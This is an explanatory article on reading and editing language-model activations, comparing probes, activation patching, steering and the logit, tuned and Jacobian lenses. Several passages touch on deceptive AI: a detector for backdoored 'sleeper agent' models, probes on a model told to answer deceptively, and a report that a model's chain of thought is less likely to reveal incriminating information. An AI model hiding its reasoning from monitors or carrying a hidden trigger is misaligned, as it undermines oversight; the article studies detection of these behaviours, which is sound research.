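# Reading and Editing a Language Model's Computation at Intermediate Layers, Compared with Activation Patching and Probing

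## How a language model computes in layers

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a score for every piece of text that could come next. The computation runs through dozens of layers, and each layer passes only lists of numbers to the next. Interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers represent and what they do. Some methods turn the numbers at an intermediate layer into something a person can read, and others change the numbers partway through a run to see whether the answer changes. Much of the current discussion starts from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026), which introduced a technique that does both. The technique represents an intermediate layer as a list of words and can exchange one of those words for another.

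### From tokens to scores

The pieces of text are tokens: common words, fragments of rarer words, punctuation marks. The model begins by looking up a vector, typically a list of several thousand numbers, for each token in the prompt. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write this step as $x^0 = W_E[t] + p$, where $W_E$ is a table with one row per token and $p$ encodes the token's position. (Most recent models bring position in later, inside the attention blocks.)

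Each layer has two blocks. The attention block moves information between positions. For each token, it computes how much weight to give the tokens before it, then copies in a weighted mixture of their information. The feed-forward block processes each position separately, and much of the model's factual recall seems to happen there.

Neither block overwrites what it receives. Each adds its output to a running vector at that position, and this running vector is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, give the update at layer $\ell$ as

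$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where MLP is the feed-forward block and $h'_\ell$ is the vector once attention has added its part. The formula leaves out some rescaling steps. Unrolled, it means that the vector at any layer equals the token's starting vector plus everything the blocks have added so far. Whatever layer 10 contributes is still there at layer 30, unless something in between has cancelled it.

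From here on, "activation" means the vector at one layer and one token position. "Depth" means how far through the layers a point lies, given as a layer number or a percentage of the total. Gurnee and colleagues take 25 evenly spaced layers and relabel them from 0 to 100.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by a fixed matrix called the unembedding, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary and so produces one score per token. The model turns the scores into probabilities, picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. In normal use, the model applies the unembedding only to the last layer's vector, so it doesn't convert vectors from the middle layers into token scores.

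Most methods assume the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. Individual coordinates are of little help, because no operation in the residual stream singles out one over another. If $\phi$ is the direction for some concept, the product $\phi^\top h$ measures how strongly the concept is present in $h$, and adding a multiple of $\phi$ to $h$ should shift the model's behaviour accordingly. In the hypothesis's favour, simple linear classifiers can detect a wide range of concepts across many models, and adding a single direction often changes behaviour as expected. But researchers have also found features that interact nonlinearly or spread over several subspaces, and Barez and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis is a useful approximation in some settings but not a general law. Models also seem to encode more concepts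 than their vectors have dimensions. If so, the directions cannot all be at right angles, and editing one concept may affect others.

### A concept that never gets written

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 continues the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". This answer depends on the animal being a spider. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the output, but Gurnee and colleagues could read it from the activations at intermediate layers.

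Questions of this form are called two-hop questions. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) defines them by treating each relation as a function and applying the second function to the result of the first. Here, the first function maps web-spinning to the spider, and the second maps the spider to its number of legs. The spider, which links the two relations, is called the bridge entity. The broader term "intermediate concept" also covers things that are not entities, such as a rhyme that a model has selected before writing the line that leads up to it.

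The model may not have to pass through "spider" to reach the answer. Training text about web-spinning animals and their eight legs could in principle teach it to go straight from the description to the number, and *Layer-Order Inversion* treats it as unclear whether models split such questions into steps or encode the combined relation directly. Smaller models often fail at hidden two-hop questions. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models of up to 8 billion parameters on a very simple case. The prompt gave three people's birth years and three statements that someone was born in the same year as one of them, then asked for a birth year. On the one-step version, every model scored at least 99.1 percent when no other text surrounded the question. On the two-step version, most stayed near the 33.3 percent expected from guessing. Only the 8-billion-parameter transformers reached about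 50 percent, and adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of that advantage.

We can ask whether "spider" is decodable from the activations at a given layer, whether the model uses it to arrive at "8", and at which layers it affects that answer.

### Why written reasoning does not settle it

Many models write a chain of thought, which is reasoning in ordinary text, before they answer. This text may not include every intermediate step, because the model runs through all its layers for every token it writes and may carry out steps there that it doesn't write down. In the spider example there is no chain of thought to read, since the model produces "8" in a single pass through its layers.

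How much room? Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, proposed measuring it as the longest chain of computation that does not pass through something readable. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, made the measure more specific and estimate it for a standard transformer as

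$$D \approx L \, (17 + \log_2 S + 4 \log_2 d)$$

with $L$ the number of layers, $S$ the length of the text in tokens, $d$ the length of the residual-stream vector, and each logarithm rounded up to a whole number. The logarithms are there because a machine can add many numbers in pairs, then add the pair sums in pairs, and so on. For a model with 32 layers, vectors of length 4,096 and a text of 8,192 tokens, the formula gives 32 × (17 + 13 + 48) = 2,496 consecutive operations. Doubling the length of the text adds only 32 more, while doubling the number of layers doubles the total. These are steps of arithmetic, and nobody knows the exchange rate between them and steps of reasoning, but the number of layers clearly sets the scale.

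Among models with public weights that reason in text, Sheffield and colleagues found none with a hidden depth above 17,000, and this figure has grown slowly in recent years. Two designs could make it grow faster. Looped transformers run the same layers several times, and latent-reasoning models feed vectors instead of words back into themselves. In both, hidden depth grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

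*Physics of Language Models* points out that a model taking two hidden hops in each written step could reason twice as deep as a model taking one, with a chain of thought of the same length. A chain of thought can also contain more steps than the model uses to reach its answer. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) tracked the probability of the final answer after each written step and found that models typically settle on an answer well before the reasoning ends, often within one step. Later steps don't change that probability, but a reader would have trouble telling them from the steps that mattered. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model's chain of thought is less likely than its predecessor's to include incriminating information, and calls for auditing techniques that go beyond reading it.

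### Decodable, used, and at what depth

Whether one can decode a quantity and whether the network uses it are different matters, and a network with three hidden units is enough to show it. This one comes from Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*. It takes a number $x$, computes the hidden values $h = (x, 0, x)$, and outputs $y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3$. The output therefore always equals the input. Suppose $x$ is 5, and someone reaches in and sets one hidden unit to 9:

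| Unit | Normal value | Can one read $x$ from it? | Output after setting it to 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | 5 | yes, exactly | 5 |
| $h_2$ | 0 | no | 23 |
| $h_3$ | 5 | yes, exactly | 9 |

A classifier trained on $h_1$ would recover the input perfectly, even though $h_1$ has no effect on the output. Training on activations can't reveal the difference between $h_1$ and $h_3$, because they are identical on every input. To find it, one has to change each of them and look at the output.

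An intervention sets an activation to a new value during a run and lets the later layers continue from there. In a language model, we run the prompt through layer $\ell$, replace the activation $h_\ell$ at one or more positions with a new value $\tilde{h}_\ell$, compute the remaining layers, and compare the output with that of the unmodified run.

Interventions can also mislead. Unit $h_2$ is always 0 in ordinary runs, so it carries no information about the input, but forcing it to 9 changes the output a lot. An effect shows that the network can respond to a change, but not that it normally relies on the thing changed. A missing effect is also inconclusive, because the model may hold the same information elsewhere or other components may compensate when one fails.

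In real networks, the information a classifier can decode from a layer's activations can differ from the information the network uses there. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a 12-layer image model that counts objects. In the final layers, a classifier could read the total count from the image patches containing objects with over 90 percent accuracy, but replacing those patches' activations with ones from an image with a different count did not change the prediction. In the middle layers, the same replacement could flip the prediction from one object to two, even though the classifier did poorly there. Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that attention is still collecting the count from the object patches in the middle layers and has stopped by the final ones.

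Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found a similar gap in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a language model, when it was instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They started with a classifier that reads truth from the activations. To see which directions the classifier relied on, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few learned directions. They then removed some of these directions at layer 20. Removing directions that the model's output was also sensitive to flipped between 13 and 27 percent of answers, depending on how many they removed. Removing directions that mattered only to the classifier flipped 6 percent, and removing random ones flipped 1 percent. Over five repeats with different random seeds, the figures were 10.5, 5.9 and 1.0 percent, so the order was the same but the gap between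 the two groups of classifier directions was narrower.

Whether a model uses information in its activations can also depend on the task. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish, and could read "Spanish" from the activations whether the model had to name the language, name a famous author who wrote in it, or continue the text. When they replaced "Spanish" with "French" inside the model, it named French as the language and Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as the author, but it still continued the text in fluent Spanish. They tested only eight passages, but the tasks differed sharply.

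In a two-hop question, finding "spider" at some layer doesn't show that the model uses it to reach the answer. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites earlier studies in which models retrieved the correct bridge entity, but their higher layers often failed to use it. In the spider example, exchanging "spider" for "ant" changes the answer to "6", which is direct evidence that the model uses the bridge entity.

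A concept can be readable at layers where changing it has little effect, so the effect of depth has to be tested separately. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that a classifier scored a perfect 1.000 at every layer of Chameleon-7B, although the layers differed in their effect on the output. Making the same edit at different depths helps to test this effect. When Gurnee and colleagues did this on two-hop questions, exchanging the intermediate concept took effect about 17 percent earlier in the layers than exchanging the answer. This is consistent with the model working out the intermediate concept, such as an animal, before the answer, such as its number of legs.

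### The main families of methods

Three kinds of method read activations without changing them. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on activations to predict a property, such as whether a prompt is about a spider. Training a probe requires labelled examples, and it can detect only properties that researchers thought to look for.

A lens is a fixed map from an intermediate activation to scores over the whole vocabulary, and its readout is a list of words ranked by score. Researchers can therefore find a concept such as "spider" without guessing it in advance, though concepts that take more than one token to name are harder to see.

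A verbalizer is a language model trained to describe another model's activation in sentences. A sentence can express how concepts relate, which a list of words cannot, but a fluent sentence may describe things that are not in the activation.

The remaining families of methods intervene on the model's computation. Activation patching replaces an activation with the one recorded at the same place in another run, such as one on a prompt about an animal with six legs. If the answer moves towards "6", the patched activation carried information that affects the answer, but the result doesn't identify that information.

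An edit to a named concept adds the concept's direction to the activation, removes it, or swaps it for another concept's direction, and is meant to leave the rest of the activation unchanged. Such edits can test a narrower claim than patching can, for example that "spider" in particular, rather than some other difference between two prompts, leads the model to "8".

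## Training a classifier on a layer (probing)

A probe tests whether a simple classifier can recover a property of the prompt from the activations at one layer. Probes take little compute to train, and Barez and colleagues count them among the most widely used tools for analysing neural networks, but a good score is hard to interpret.

### Fitting a probe

Suppose we want to know at which layers "spider" is decodable. We collect prompts and label each one $y = 1$ if it refers to a spider without naming it, as "the animal that spins webs" does, or $y = 0$ if it refers to some other animal. We run every prompt through the model and record the activation $h$ at one layer and one token position, such as the last. The rest of the procedure uses only these vectors and their labels, not the language model.

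On most of these examples we fit

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

where $p$ is the estimated probability that the label is 1, $w$ holds one weight per coordinate and $b$ is a constant. Fitting means choosing $w$ and $b$ so that $p$ is high on the spider prompts and low on the rest. For a linear classifier this is a convex problem, so the fit cannot get stuck in a poor local optimum. We then measure accuracy on held-out prompts. These should differ in wording from the training prompts: if "web" occurs in every spider prompt, a detector for the word "web" will score perfectly. Finally, we repeat the procedure at every layer and plot accuracy against depth.

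Many papers report AUC instead of accuracy. AUC is the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Unlike accuracy, AUC doesn't require choosing a cut-off.

Researchers were training classifiers on word vectors by 2015, according to *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a critical review of the method. Probing a deep network layer by layer goes back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which studied image classifiers. In one of these, ResNet-50, the probes' error fell almost steadily with depth, from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the last block.

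A linear classifier can read the category more easily from deeper layers, even though they hold no more information about it than the pixels did, since each layer computes its output from the layer before. Alain and Bengio illustrate this by comparing a photograph of a lion with a dump of raw file data. The dump contains more information, but only the photograph would warn someone of the danger. If accuracy on "spider" jumps at some layer, the concept has become linearly readable there, but the model may have held the same information earlier in a form that a linear classifier couldn't easily use.

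They also probed a small network before training. Its random layers cut the probe's error on handwritten digits from 8 to 2 percent, so a probe can do well even on an untrained network.

### The difference of means

A simpler recipe skips the fitting. We average the activations of the positive examples, average those of the negative ones, and subtract:

$$w = \mu_{\text{yes}} - \mu_{\text{no}}$$

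The score for a new activation is its dot product with $w$, or the cosine of the angle between the two. Very few examples can be enough to find $w$. Barez and colleagues describe a detector that MacDiarmid and colleagues built in 2024 for "sleeper agents", models trained to behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. The detector's direction came from pairs of examples, such as a question about whether the model was doing something dangerous, answered once with "yes" and once with "no". No example contained the trigger or the harmful behaviour, yet the detector detected triggered prompts with an AUC above 0.99. This seems to work because triggered and untriggered activations lie so far apart that many directions separate them. The method can therefore detect the behaviour, but it reveals little about how the behaviour works.

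The two recipes can give different directions. Suppose a concept adds 1 to the first coordinate, while unrelated noise adds the same random amount to both the first and the second. The averages differ only in the first coordinate, so the difference of means is $(1, 0)$. Fitting a classifier gives $(1, -1)$ instead, because subtracting the second coordinate cancels the noise. This direction detects the concept better, but adding it to an activation also changes the second coordinate, which is unrelated to the concept.

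Something like this may happen in language models. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) compared how well fitted probes and contrastive vectors distinguished three kinds of failure on medical questions. They were almost equally accurate, at 51.2 and 51.5 percent against 34.6 percent for a random control, but the cosine between their directions was only 0.23 to 0.54. Accuracy alone was therefore not enough to choose which direction to edit along.

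### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe has its own parameters, and with enough of them it can learn the task from the labels instead of finding the answer in the activations. In part-of-speech tagging, for example, if the probe can tell from the activation which word is at a position, it can memorise that "dog" is a noun.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag from the same set of 45 and kept it fixed wherever the word appeared. The tags have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can only get them right by memorising. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

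$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on random labels}$$

Suppose one probe scores 0.97 on the real labels and 0.92 on the random ones, and another scores 0.90 and 0.60. The first is more accurate, but its selectivity is 0.05, compared with 0.30 for the second. It is weaker evidence because memorising could account for nearly all of its score.

Hewitt and Liang's own results are similar. On ELMo, a language model from before the transformer era, a linear probe scored 97.2 percent on parts of speech and 71.2 on random tags. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8, so it gained 0.1 points on parts of speech while selectivity, the gap between the two scores, fell from 26.0 to 4.5. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, the most popular remedy at the time, did not reliably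 improve selectivity.

Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. ELMo's first layer scored slightly higher than its second on accuracy (97.2 to 96.6) but lower on selectivity (26.0 to 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suspect that the probe can identify the word more easily from the first layer, which makes memorising easier. Accuracy may therefore peak at a layer only because the probe can memorise more easily there.

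*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks are nothing like language. In real text "love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task always gives it the same tag, so the best possible solver simply memorises the tags. According to Belinkov, the paper also argues that the most complex probe gives the best estimate of how much information the activations hold. That seems right for measuring the amount of information. But someone who wants to follow a model's computation has more reason to care how easily the next layers could extract that information, and simple probes are a better guide to this.

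Belinkov points out that control tasks also suit properties of words better than properties of whole prompts. When whole prompts are labelled at random, a probe can't generalise to held-out prompts, so its control accuracy would be near chance however powerful it was. For "spider", comparing with probes trained on a randomised copy of the network would be more informative.

### Using the probe's direction to edit

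Even a selective probe doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe finds. Belinkov describes experiments in which probes could recover a linguistic property from models even though the property had the same value in every example the models were trained on, and so was useless for the task.

Some recent models show the same gap between reading and editing. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* reports that a probe on BAGEL, a multimodal model, scored at least 0.999 at every layer, but edits along the probed directions had no spatially selective effect. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) tested whether four models encode which category a thing belongs to. In two Llama models, decoding this relation and editing it to change the predicted word both worked relatively well. In Qwen3 14B, decoding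 accuracy was often reasonable, but the same kind of edit only weakly controlled the model's predictions.

Causal probing tries to close the gap by editing the activation along the probe's direction and letting the run continue. One option is to erase the property:

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

After this step $w \cdot \tilde{h} = 0$, so the probe gives the same output, $\sigma(b)$, for every prompt. Another option is to flip it. The simplest version reflects the activation across the probe's decision boundary:

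$$\tilde{h} = h - 2\,\frac{w \cdot h + b}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

Flipping reverses the sign of $w \cdot h + b$, which turns $p$ into $1 - p$. It works best for properties with two natural values, such as singular and plural. Flipping a spider probe would give "not a spider", without specifying which animal's legs the model should count.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used erasure on BERT, a model that predicts words from the text on both sides. A single projection is rarely enough to erase a property, because a new probe can usually detect it along another direction. So they trained a probe, removed its directions, trained another on what was left, and repeated this until no linear probe did better than always guessing the most common label. For comparison, they removed the same number of random directions. Before any edit, BERT predicted words with 94 percent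 accuracy.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Commonest label | Directions removed | Word accuracy after erasing | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Grammatical dependency | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |

The start of a phrase is easy to decode, but erasing it did not hurt prediction. Part of speech clearly matters, since removing random directions instead hurt prediction far less. I would put little weight on the last row because BERT's vectors have 768 coordinates, and removing 738 directions of any kind leaves almost nothing to predict with.

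Elazar and colleagues tested six properties and found no correlation between probe accuracy and the damage from erasing a property, though with six data points they could have detected only a very strong correlation. The table covers only edits to BERT's final representation, and Elazar and colleagues suggest that the model may process phrase boundaries at an earlier stage.

The probe's weights are also a poor guide to which parts of its direction matter. In experiments with a truth probe, Tiwari and colleagues first chose learned features by how closely they aligned with the probe. When they also took into account how active the features were, they flipped 17.6 percent of answers, nearly three times as many as with alignment alone.

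### Checking the edit itself

An edit can leave part of the property in place, or it can damage something else. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) measures both problems using subject-verb agreement in BERT. In "the boy with the keys locks the door", the verb is singular because "boy" is, and the plural "keys", which is nearer the verb, is a distraction. A good edit should change the grammatical number of the subject without changing that of the nearer noun.

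To check this, they trained a second set of probes, called validation probes, on separate data in which the two numbers were statistically independent. Completeness compares the probabilities $\hat{P}$ that a validation probe gives after the edit with the probabilities $P^*$ that a perfect edit would produce:

$$C = 1 - \delta(\hat{P}, P^*)$$

Here $\delta$ is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. For a flip to plural, $P^*$ assigns all the probability to plural. For an erasure, $P^*$ is an even split, and a rescaling keeps the score between 0 and 1. Selectivity, $S$, measures how little the probe's output for the other property moved, and is unrelated to Hewitt and Liang's selectivity. Reliability is the harmonic mean of $C$ and $S$, $R = 2CS/(C + S)$, which is low whenever either score is low, so an edit that does nothing gets a low reliability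 despite its perfect selectivity.

These are the results in BERT's final layer, with each method at its most reliable setting:

| Method | Type of edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | flip, linear probe | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | flip, nonlinear probe | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | flip, nonlinear probe | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | flip, nonlinear probe | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
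| INLP | erasure, linear | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | erasure, linear | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

INLP is the repeated erasure that Elazar and colleagues used. AlterRep uses the same classifiers, so the large difference between the two methods comes from flipping instead of erasing. Canby and colleagues suspect that the idea of erasure is at fault. No English sentence has a subject that is neither singular nor plural, so an erased activation is unlike anything the validation probes were trained on. It is therefore hard to tell whether the erasures failed or the test could not detect a successful one.

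No method was reliable at every depth. The nonlinear flips did best in layers 1 to 9 and AlterRep in layers 10 to 12, which suggests that BERT encodes number less linearly in its earlier layers. More reliable edits also tended to change the model's behaviour more. BERT's accuracy on verb forms is normally 98.6 percent, and AlterRep reduced it to nearly zero at most settings.

In *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026) applied the framework to two newer models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the much smaller Pythia-70M. On the same kind of sentences in Llama, AlterRep reached a reliability of 0.77, PGD 0.47 and FGSM 0.42. Their own method, HDMI, reached 0.87 without using a probe to make the edit. It moves the activation in whatever direction most raises the score of the wanted token over the original one, for example "are" over "is". The argument for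 avoiding a probe is that the boundary it learns may differ from the one the model relies on. But they mostly edited the final layer, where raising "are" over "is" changes the output almost by construction, so a high score there is only weak evidence about how the model worked out whether the subject was singular or plural.

### Answers held before the written reasoning

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses both probing and editing to study whether a model's answer is determined before it writes its reasoning. The study tested five instruction-tuned models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The models answered four kinds of yes-or-no questions: whether a sentence contains an anachronism, whether an action is socially acceptable, whether a statement about sport is plausible, and whether a conclusion follows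 from some premises.

Cox and colleagues first changed only the text. They took questions that a model had answered correctly and replaced its reasoning with an ellipsis, or with similar reasoning that pointed to the wrong answer. Then they built a difference-of-means probe from 500 training examples per task to predict the model's eventual answer from its activation at the colon in "Let's think step by step:", the last token before the reasoning. The ranges below cover the five models.

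| Task | Probe AUC | Answers changed, reasoning removed | Answers changed, misleading reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.988–1.000 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Social acceptability | 0.993–0.998 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Sports | 0.808–0.961 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logical deduction | 0.688–0.878 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

On the first two tasks, the probe can decode the answer almost perfectly before the model writes any reasoning. The probe also seems to track the model's answer, not just the correct answer. Qwen 2.5 1.5B got only 67.2 percent of the anachronism questions right, so a probe that tracked only the correct answer would have scored far below 0.988 at predicting the model's answers.

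Reasoning helps most on logical deduction, where it raised the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B from 65.4 to 89.6 percent, compared with 87.4 to 87.8 percent on anachronisms. Probes were weaker on logical deduction, which fits the idea that the model works out the answer while writing. It is a little surprising, then, that removing the reasoning changed so few answers. Perhaps the models can still compute the answer in a single pass, at a token after the colon, when the prompt demands it.

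To find out whether the direction matters, Cox and colleagues used steering, which adds a chosen direction to the activation:

$$\tilde{h}_t = h_t + \alpha w$$

They did this at the layer with the best probe and at every token $t$ after the prompt, increasing the strength $\alpha$ in steps of 2 up to 20 in either direction. They compared the probe's direction $w$ with a random direction of the same length at right angles to it. For every model and task, the probe's direction flipped more answers. The flip rate for random pushes tended to level off near 50 percent, as expected from guessing between two answers. The gap was widest in the two largest models, mainly because random pushes flipped fewer of their answers. At high strengths the models increasingly failed to give a readable answer, so most of the runs ended early.

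When steering produced a wrong answer, the written reasoning often went wrong in one of two ways. In the first, which Cox and colleagues call confabulation, the model invents a false premise that supports the new answer. For example, one steered model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and based its conclusion on that. The second is non-entailment, where the premises are true but the conclusion doesn't follow. One model wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit, then rejected the statement that they were.

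Some of the steered answers support Cox and colleagues' view that confabulation is a sign the model can still reason, since it has to pick a falsehood that fits, but many were plainly incoherent. In a random sample of 200 answers that GPT-5-mini had classified, 108 combined false premises with a conclusion that didn't follow, 47 were confabulations and 40 were cases of non-entailment. When GPT-5-mini classified them again, it gave the same label 81.5 percent of the time.

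Another problem is that the edit covered the tokens of the final answer too, so it may have pushed the model directly towards "yes" or "no" without changing any earlier belief. Cox and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest stopping the edit before the answer begins. Without that test, the experiment shows that a direction available before the reasoning can change the answer, but not whether the answer was already fixed at that point.

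The result may not carry over to models trained to reason at length. In GPT-OSS 20B, the probe's AUC exceeded 0.9 only on anachronisms, and even there steering had a negligible effect compared with the random direction. *ChainSearch* (2026) trained probes at successive stages of a reasoning trace and found that they could predict whether the final answer would be correct well above chance early on, and generally better at later stages. It also cautions that the probe's direction may not be the best for steering.

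### What a probe can't look for

All of these experiments began with someone choosing a property and labelling examples of it. Belinkov considers this an inherent limit of the method, and says researchers tend to study properties for which annotated data already exist, often only in English, and properties they expect to matter for the task. Some work has tried to train probes that learn their own categories, but Belinkov calls this an isolated effort.

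A low score is also hard to interpret, because the property may be present in a form too complex for the probe to extract. Barez and colleagues recommend using probes to generate hypotheses, then testing them with interventions. Probing is faster than editing, so researchers can probe every layer and run editing experiments only on the promising ones.

For the spider question, a probe works if someone has already guessed that the model represents a spider. A classifier with a hundred animal labels would widen the search, but if the model reached "8" through an octopus missing from the list, or through a concept that isn't an animal, neither probe could identify it.

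## Reading a layer as a ranked list of words

Unlike a probe, a lens doesn't require researchers to guess which concepts to look for, because it uses the unembedding to score every token in the vocabulary. The unembedding matches the last layer, but a middle layer may use other directions for the same concepts. The three main lenses correct for this mismatch in different ways.

### The logit lens

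The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist published in 2020, makes no correction. It treats an activation $h_\ell$ from layer $\ell$ as if it had come from the last layer:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell))$$

Here $W_U$ is the unembedding, and norm is the rescaling that the model performs just before applying it. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1, without changing their order.

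Reading a layer this way needs no training, and it works better than one might expect because much of the information in a middle layer is still in the residual stream at the end. The readouts get worse in earlier layers. On a two-hop prompt about the colour of Mars, Gurnee and colleagues found "Mars" and "red" at the top of the list in the upper layers, but below 58 percent depth the top entries were fragments such as "vah" and "valea".

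In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Furman and colleagues (2023) could not get plausible predictions from BLOOM or GPT-Neo, two families of open models, using the logit lens. Even where it seemed to work, they found its readouts hard to interpret because of representational drift, meaning that a model may represent the same feature differently at different layers.

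### The tuned lens

Their remedy, the tuned lens, learns a correction for each layer:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell))$$

Training adjusts the matrix $A_\ell$ and the constant vector $b_\ell$ until the lens's probabilities match the model's final output as closely as possible.

That goal makes the tuned lens good at predicting the answer but poor at showing the steps before it. An early layer might hold "colour" and "planet" but not yet "Mars". The final output will probably be a colour word, and "red" is a reasonable guess, so training rewards a map that ranks "red" first. It gives no reward for ranking "Mars" highly, because the model never outputs that word. On the Mars prompt, the tuned lens put "red" first from 38 percent depth onwards. The intermediate concepts sometimes appeared in its list, but output predictions took the top places.

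Gurnee and colleagues also found that, in the first third of the layers, the tuned lens's readouts became almost identical to the logit lens's when they dropped the constant $b_\ell$. This constant is the same for every prompt, so the tuned lens predicts better at those depths mainly because it has learned which tokens are common in general.

### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, is the method that Gurnee and colleagues introduced. They measured what happens to the model's output when an activation changes slightly. Adding a small vector $\delta$ to the activation at position $t$ changes the last layer's vector at the same position and at later positions $t'$ by approximately

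$$\Delta h_{\text{final},t'} \approx \frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\,\delta$$

The fraction is a matrix of derivatives called the Jacobian. It has one row for each coordinate of the final vector and one column for each coordinate of the activation. The J-lens uses the average of these matrices over pairs of positions and over about 1,000 prompts:

$$J_\ell = \operatorname*{average}_{\text{prompts},\;t,\;t' \ge t}\;\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}$$

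To read an activation, one multiplies it by this matrix and then continues as in the logit lens:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, this is the logit lens.

A model with two coordinates and two tokens shows the difference. Let the unembedding row for "spider" be $(1, 0)$ and the row for "web" be $(0, 1)$, and let the remaining layers exchange the two coordinates:

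$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad h = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 3 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Jh = \begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The logit lens reads $h$ directly, so "web" scores 3 and "spider" 1. The J-lens reads $Jh$, so "spider" scores 3 and "web" 1, which is the order in which the model will rank them. If norm divides each vector by its root-mean-square size, here $\sqrt{5}$, both lenses give their top word a probability of about 71 percent, even though the logit lens's top word is wrong.

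The rows of $W_U J_\ell$ are the J-lens vectors, one for each token. In the example, the J-lens vector for "spider" is $(0, 1)$, although the token's unembedding row is $(1, 0)$. A token's score is the dot product of its J-lens vector with the activation, up to a scaling factor that all tokens share. Each J-lens vector therefore works like the weights of a probe, but computing it requires no labelled examples.

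### Why average, and why include later tokens

The Jacobian is constant in the two-coordinate model, but in a language model it depends on the prompt. A Jacobian from a single prompt mixes how the model would come to say a concept with how the model uses that concept in that prompt. For example, in the question about legs, strengthening "spider" also raises "8".

Averaging over prompts reduces the second part. Suppose strengthening "spider" raises the score of the word "spider" by 1 in each of four prompts. It also raises a different word by 2 in each prompt: "8", "silk", "bite" and "attic". On any single prompt, the other word's score rises more than that of "spider". Averaged over the four prompts, "spider" rises by 1 and each of the other words by 0.5. Gurnee and colleagues describe what is left as the model's general disposition to put the concept into words.

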